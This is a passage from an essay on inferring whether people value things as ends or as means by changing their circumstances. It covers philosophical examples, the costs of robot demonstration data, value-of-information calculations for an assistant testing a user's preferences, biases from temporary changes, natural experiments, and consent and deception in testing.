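Nobody can carry out Moore's test, since whoever ran it would have to vanish along with everything else. But it can still be useful as a question. Someone who campaigns to protect a remote forest may want to visit it or let other people enjoy it. We can ask whether the forest's survival would matter even if no one ever saw it again. In that case neither purpose could be met, but the forest and its history would remain.

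### Ends that began as means

What someone values can also change over the years. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it buys. But some people come to want money more than anything they could buy with it, and still want it after their other desires have faded. Mill thought the same could happen with virtue. A person may first behave well to win approval or avoid punishment, and later want to be good for its own sake. Mill wrote that money or virtue then becomes part of the person's happiness and is no longer just a means to it.

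Suppose the learner gives a miser everything he could buy, and he keeps saving. The learner can conclude that money is an end for him now, but the result doesn't show why he started to save. If the learner had run the same test when he was 20, he might have stopped saving. The defender of the test should therefore date each result and repeat the test every few years.

Mill also noticed that habit can keep people doing what they once did from desire, and he denied that this makes the thing good in itself. The learner could check for habit by moving the miser's wealth into a form he has never handled, such as shares. If he watches the share price as anxiously as he once counted his coins, a habit of counting coins does not explain his anxiety well. He may lose all interest in old banknotes when the government withdraws them. The banknotes would then be another conditional end, since he wants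 them only as long as they are money.

Harry Frankfurt's *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992) makes it harder to separate the two categories. Frankfurt argued that without things we care about for their own sakes, our activities would have no point and we would be bored. Having such an end is therefore useful, but only to someone who cares about it for its own sake.

David Schmidtz describes Kate, a teenager who wants a career to devote herself to but doesn't know which. Suppose she settles on surgery. She chose it in order to have something to care about, so surgery may look like a means. To test this, the learner could offer her another career that is just as absorbing. At 17 she might easily accept. If at 40 she would refuse, even with the retraining paid for and no loss of income or status, surgery has probably become an end for her. The offer tests only her reason for practising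 surgery today, which is different from her reason for choosing it.

*The Paradox of the End* goes further than Frankfurt, arguing that the goal people strive for may have no value in itself and matter only because it gives their efforts direction. Reaching it can then be a loss. On this view, people should sometimes be unhappy when someone else achieves their goal for them. A scientist might spend ten years looking for a cure, then hear that another laboratory has found one. If she wanted only the cure, she should be delighted, as Batson's most sympathetic volunteers were when the threat of shocks disappeared without their help. If she needed the search, she may be miserable and start looking for another disease to work on.

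She could easily want the cure and also want to be the one who finds it. To see how much each matters to her, the learner could let her choose between continuing her own work and giving her funding to a rival who would finish sooner. If she keeps the funding when the rival would be a month faster but gives it up when the rival would be a year faster, she wants both.

### When the change creates or destroys the value

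Robert Shope (1978) named the "conditional fallacy", a mistake philosophers often make when they define something by what would happen under some condition. They forget that the condition might change the thing they are defining. For example, a fragile glass might have a guardian who would magically strengthen it the moment anything struck it. The glass is fragile now, even though it wouldn't break if struck.

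Rosa may be like the glass. Suppose she has always gardened for food, and worrying about the harvest has kept her from enjoying it. When the canteen opens, she stops worrying and begins to enjoy the digging. Her continued gardening shows that it is an end for her now that food is free, but not that it was one before.

A test can also destroy the motive it is meant to detect, as when a promised certificate made children less interested in drawing. Friendships are especially easy to damage. Ben suspects that Carla likes him only for the lifts he gives her to work, so he pretends that his car has broken down. Carla finds out and stops seeing him because she is hurt that he tested her. Ben concludes that she only wanted the lifts, but she may have been a true friend until he lied to her.

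David Lewis dealt with cases like the glass by asking what it would do if something struck it while it kept its present structure. Similarly, we can ask what Rosa would do if her meals were free and she still wanted exactly what she wants today. The earlier proofs make the same assumption by holding the reward function fixed. In practice, the learner can only try to approximate this condition.

A brief change gives Rosa less time to develop new wants, but also less time to learn what the change means for her, as the well-fed rats had to. The argument's second premise can therefore be false in a short test, and its third premise can be false in a long one.

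The learner can get around this by comparing ordinary days before and after a long test. Suppose gardening was worth 2 more to Rosa than resting on an ordinary day, and the months with the canteen open added 1 to her enjoyment of it. After the canteen closes, she will garden on about 95% of days instead of 88%. A neighbour who never had free meals can serve as a comparison, in case good weather has had the same effect. If Rosa goes back to 88%, the canteen probably hasn't changed her wants in any lasting way, though she might still have enjoyed gardening more while it was open.

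Supplying the same thing in several ways also helps. Rosa may resent her neighbour's pumpkins but not a prize from a raffle. If she behaves the same way in both cases, resentment is unlikely to be the reason. Ben could have avoided the problem by waiting until his car really broke down and seeing whether Carla still came round at the weekend.

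## What does the approach cost, and when is it worth it?

Ben's test may have cost him a friend. Most tests cost less, but a learner should still compare the price with what it expects to gain. There are five main kinds of cost, and their sizes depend heavily on the setting:

| Cost | Robot laboratory | Rosa's garden |
|---|---|---|
| Making the change | Moving an object or editing a simulation | Running a canteen |
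| Collecting each demonstration | Paying a skilled operator | Looking over the fence |
| Waiting for the demonstrator to adapt | A little practice | A growing season or more |
| Harm to the demonstrator or others | Usually slight | Lost food, lost enjoyment, a local pumpkin seller with no customers |
| Errors because the demonstrator knows the purpose | Usually slight, since the operator is doing a set task | Large, if Rosa wants something from the learner |

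### When demonstrations are the expensive part

Villin and colleagues designed their method for settings like the robot laboratory. They point out that a laboratory can easily vary an object's mass or friction, and a driving simulator can vary the road conditions, but every demonstration needs a skilled person.

These people usually demonstrate by teleoperation, steering the robot by remote control. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, estimate that the labour for one usable hour of teleoperated data costs about $290 in North America, or $190 to $520 under different assumptions. A supplier in China quoted them about $117 for the full service.

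Much of this money pays for resetting the scene between demonstrations. *Traj2Action* (2025) reports 301 minutes spent recording 1,003 robot demonstrations and another 278 minutes spent resetting. *Mulligan* (2026) gives timings for only one session, in which 200 episodes took about 5.2 hours and produced 104 minutes of recorded behaviour. Teleoperation can also occupy two people at once. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), it yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. At these rates, a learner that chooses its environments well enough to need only a fifth as many demonstrations saves a lot of money.

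Simulation can reduce the cost further. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a coding agent studies one recording of a robot, rebuilds the task in a simulator and writes a program that performs it. A video model then makes the result look real. The first hour of data for a task costs $107 on average, and each further hour costs $81. Robots trained only on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. *DREAM* (2026) reports that a generated demonstration is worth less than a teleoperated one but costs about a tenth as much to make.

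These savings are little help in telling ends from means. The coding agent receives a description of the task and of what counts as success, and writes a program to achieve exactly that. A learner that watched the program fold towels under a hundred conditions would only rediscover the goal in the request, not whether the towels' owner likes them folded or just needs them to fit in a cupboard. Similarly, the method in *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) can produce a new episode every 3.6 seconds, compared with about 48 seconds for teleoperation, but all 2,000 episodes come from a single human demonstration.

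For this purpose, simulation helps only if a person still makes the choices. In *Lucid-XR* (2026), people demonstrated tasks in virtual reality, where they could reset the scene with a button. They collected roughly twice as many demonstrations in half an hour as people using a real robot did. As with the gardening game, learning from these choices requires the assumption that people want the same things in the simulation as outside it.

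### When the change is the expensive part

In homes, jobs and markets, by contrast, changing the environment is usually harder than observing behavior. Rosa gardens whether or not anyone is studying her, and travel cards and electricity meters record millions of choices that people would have made anyway. But someone has to pay for a canteen, and an employer will rarely change everyone's wages for a study. The learner should therefore make few changes and watch for a long time after each one.

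The theory of Villin and colleagues gives some idea of how long. After the warm-up, their error bound depends on the total number of demonstrations, so the learner can collect them in large batches. Past a certain batch size, more demonstrations in the same environment no longer improve the bound. If every action has only one possible result, that limit is d × H² demonstrations per change of environment, where d is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the environments can reveal and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. With two such aspects and ten steps, the limit is 200. The theory assumes that each demonstration starts afresh, but Rosa's weeding on Tuesday affects what she has to do on Wednesday.

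Kleine Buening and colleagues also allow for environments that take a lot of work to build. Their learner can choose from a small new set of candidates each time, so nobody has to build every possible environment in advance.

Waiting for the full response can be a bigger burden than making the change. *The Long-Run Dynamics of Electricity Demand* (Deryugina, MacKay and Reif, 2020) examines large, long-lasting price changes in more than 250 Illinois communities. Its estimates imply that a 10% price rise reduces household electricity use by 0.9% in the first six months and by 2.7% two years later. A learner that stopped after six months would see only a third of the later response and would underestimate how much people care about the money.

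### The most a test is worth

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change what the assistant does and the expected gain outweighs the burden of testing. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this rule to decide when an AI system should ask its user a question. The system estimates how much better it would do, on average, after hearing the answer than by acting now, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In their experiments, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

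The same arithmetic works for Alice's pill. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant thinks it equally likely that she eats vegetables as an end and as a means. If it treats a means as an end, it serves her food she hates every night, a loss of 10. If it treats an end as a means, it wastes effort on healthier ice cream that she doesn't want, a loss of 4. The pill test gives the right answer 85% of the time, whichever is true. These are the expected losses:

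| What the assistant knows | It treats vegetables as an end | It treats vegetables as a means |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| The test indicates an end | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The test indicates a means | 8.5 | 0.6 |

Without a test, the assistant should treat vegetables as a means and accept an expected loss of 2. If it runs the test, it should follow the result. The two results are equally likely, so its expected loss is then the average of 1.5 and 0.6, or 1.05. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 2 − 1.05 = 0.95. If avoiding one unit of loss is worth $100 to Alice, the assistant should spend no more than $95 on the test, including the value of her time.

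*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* uses the term "buying price" for the most one should pay for information. The calculation above assumes that Alice is indifferent to risk. If she would pay extra to avoid the worst outcome, the buying price can differ from the expected gain.

A less accurate test may be worth nothing. With these losses, the assistant should treat vegetables as an end only if it is more than 71% sure (10/14) that they are one. If it starts from even odds, a test that is right 70% of the time can make it at most 70% sure, so it would treat vegetables as a means whatever the result.

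The starting odds matter in the same way. If the assistant starts with a 20% probability that vegetables are an end, the 85% test can raise this to at most 59%, which is too low to change the menu. The test is worth running only if the starting probability is between about 31% and 93%. Outside that range, it would still give the assistant information, which is why *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) objects to choosing questions by information gain alone.

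Whether to repeat a test depends on its first result. If the assistant can run the pill test again and the errors are independent, a second test is worth up to about 0.77 after a result indicating that vegetables are an end. After a result indicating that they are a means, a second test is worth nothing, because even a contrary result would only return the odds to even, and at even odds the assistant already treats vegetables as a means.

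Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add that an assistant may not need to ask first when the user can easily correct it afterwards. In their tests on simulated users, the system often acted without asking when corrections were easy. If Alice could reject an unwelcome dinner at once, both losses might shrink to a tenth of their size, and the test would be worth only 0.095. But she would have to notice the mistake. If she eats vegetables for her health, she may accept them every night without complaint and never learn that the assistant could have found her a healthy ice cream.

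### Smaller changes

Making the change smaller may not save money, because the learner then has to observe for much longer. Suppose the canteen gives Rosa a quarter of her food instead of all of it. If she gardens only for food, her advantage from gardening falls from 2 to 1.25, and she gardens on 78% of days. If she enjoys gardening for itself, she gardens on 88%. Because these rates are so close, a learner starting from even odds would need about 100 days to become 97% sure that she enjoys it, compared with four or five days when all her food is free.

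Losing a quarter of her food for a hundred days would take 25 days' worth of food from Rosa, so with the smaller change she loses more food and the test takes longer. The smaller change is still a good choice when the harm grows faster than the size of the change. For example, losing a quarter of her crop would inconvenience Rosa, while losing all of it might leave her hungry.

### Temporary changes

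Shortening the change can distort the result. In the early 1970s, US researchers were testing a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment as the family earns more. Metcalf and Cain (1972), in *Interpreting the Results of Short-Duration Income-Maintenance Experiments*, explained why a test lasting a few years would give biased answers about a permanent programme.

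The payments make a family richer, so its members can afford to work less. But three years of payments add much less to lifetime income than permanent payments would, so a short experiment understates this effect. If the real interest rate is 10% and the family plans 30 years ahead, permanent payments would have about 3.8 times the measured effect.

The programme also reduces what people gain from an extra hour of work. If the reduction lasts only three years, they have a reason to take time off now and work more later, so a short experiment overstates this second effect.

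A temporary change can therefore mislead a learner in either direction. People may look more attached to their work than they are if they briefly receive free money, and less attached if they briefly earn less per hour. To measure the first bias, Metcalf and Cain suggest giving families the same payments for different lengths of time and telling each family at the start how long its payments will last. Extending the payments later would not work, because the families would already have planned for a short programme.

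The experiments in Seattle and Denver included three-year and five-year payments. *Are There Treatment Duration Differences* (Stephens, 2007) re-examines the original results, in which members of two-parent households reduced their work significantly more under the five-year payments. About 60% of all the households were also enrolled in a job-training experiment, which complicates the comparison.

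People may also wait for a change to end, or stock up before it starts. If the council locks the garden for a week, Rosa may stay at home until it reopens, and the learner would then underestimate how much she wants to garden. In a survey taken shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, about 40% of Americans said they were likely to stockpile goods ahead of expected tariffs, according to Chicago Booth's *Americans Are Stockpiling Ahead of Trump’s Tariffs*.

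Car buyers did something similar when US tax credits for electric vehicles expired on 30 September 2025. Battery-electric vehicles reached a record 12% of sales that month, then stayed below 6% for the rest of the year (EIA, *Electric vehicle sales fell as hybrid vehicle sales continued to rise*, 2026). A learner comparing October with September might conclude that half the buyers had wanted only the credit.

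However, sales over a longer period suggest that much of the drop in electric vehicle sales may have come from people who bought a few months early. Cox Automotive counted 234,000 sold in the last quarter, 46% fewer than in the one before, which implies about 433,000 in the earlier quarter. The two quarters total about 667,000, slightly more than half of the 1.30 million sold in 2024. To find out how many people wanted the car without the credit, the learner would have to wait until the effect of these early purchases had passed.

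### Letting events make the change

Strikes, power cuts, new prices and lottery wins can change people's circumstances without effort or expense on the learner's part. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow regular commuters before, during and after the strike.

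Some commuters never went back to their old routes, although every station had reopened by 7 February. Larcom and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction had not been taking their best route. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests people had not known about the alternatives.

A learner can misread what someone wants if it assumes that her ordinary behaviour is the best way to get it. If a commuter passes through the same station every morning, the learner might conclude that she likes something there, when she has only failed to notice a shorter walk. When a strike blocks her usual route, the disruption also teaches her about other routes, so her behaviour after the strike is better evidence of what she wants than her behaviour before it.

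The learner can't choose what an event changes, and several things often change at once. Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler (2026), in *Paying More and Buying Less*, studied household spending under the 2025 US tariffs. For an average increase in tariff exposure, prices rose by 1 to 2%, but spending fell by about 4%. The fall was concentrated among middle-income households that had room to cut back and were worried about tariffs. A learner that attributed the whole fall to higher prices would overestimate how much people care about small price differences.

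Relying on unplanned events also leaves gaps in the records. The London study covered people who used the Underground on every working day outside the strike, so it could not include anyone who switched to a bicycle for good. An experimenter could have followed those people and chosen at random whose station to close.

### When the demonstrator knows the purpose

Unlike the people on the Underground, Rosa might try to impress the researcher if she hears that the council will turn her garden into a car park unless the test shows that she loves gardening.

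Suppose she gardens only for food, and helping to save the plot is worth 3 to her on each day of the test. This raises her advantage from gardening on a free-food day from −1 to 2, so she gardens on 88% of those days instead of 27%. The learner predicts the same rate for someone who enjoys gardening and isn't trying to save the plot. If its model leaves out the car park, more days of testing will only increase the probability it assigns to the wrong answer.

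Demonstrators can also gain by seeming to stop a pursuit. For example, under a negative income tax, payments rise as reported earnings fall, so a participant who hides some earnings receives more money and appears to have cut back on work.

Even a helpful demonstrator can distort the result. If Alice wants the assistant to understand that she hates vegetables, she may choose ice cream on every evening with the pill, although she would normally have vegetables on one evening in eight. The assistant will reach the right conclusion but overestimate how strongly she prefers ice cream.

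The best remedy is to ensure that nothing the demonstrator wants depends on the result. The council could promise to keep the garden whatever the learner finds. Records from before anyone planned the test are also safer evidence than behaviour during it. If a motive to mislead remains, the learner should lower its estimate of the test's accuracy and reconsider whether the test is worth running.

### Harm and consent

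Testing often imposes losses on the demonstrator that the learner's budget doesn't include. In the earlier example with three possible ends, free food and an inedible crop gave the learner nearly the same amount of information, but they affect Rosa very differently. On an ordinary day, gardening is worth 2 to her under all three hypotheses. Free food raises the value of her best option to 3 if food is her end and otherwise leaves it at 2, so it never makes her worse off. An inedible crop lowers that value from 2 to 0 if her end is food or food she has grown herself. If the three ends are equally likely, she loses an average of 1.33 on each day of that test.

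The learner should consider this loss when choosing a test, which gives it another reason to start with free food and spoil the crop only if Rosa keeps gardening. Locking the garden differs from these tests because it harms her most if she values gardening for itself.

The test may harm people who never agreed to take part. If the learner gives free pumpkins to the whole village, the local pumpkin seller loses her customers.

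The learner needs permission to run a test even when the test is worth more than it costs. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes AI assistants that keep a record of what the user has authorised, separate from their estimates of what a question is worth. The record changes only when the user gives or withdraws consent and this is verified. By the same principle, Alice's assistant may not slip the pill into her tea without her consent, even though the test is worth 0.95 and costs 0.10.

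Deception avoids the need for a real change, but it can still do harm. If the inspector told Rosa that her soil was contaminated when it wasn't, nobody would have to spoil the ground, but she would still throw away good food. If she found out, she might not believe the next announcement, which would ruin any later test. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, and it requires researchers to explain the deception as early as they can.

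Asking for consent can make the result less accurate, because people who know what the learner is testing may change what they do. One compromise is to ask for consent without revealing the hypothesis. Alice could agree to let the assistant vary some things about her dinners for a month, knowing that she can stop at any time and that it will tell her afterwards what it was testing.
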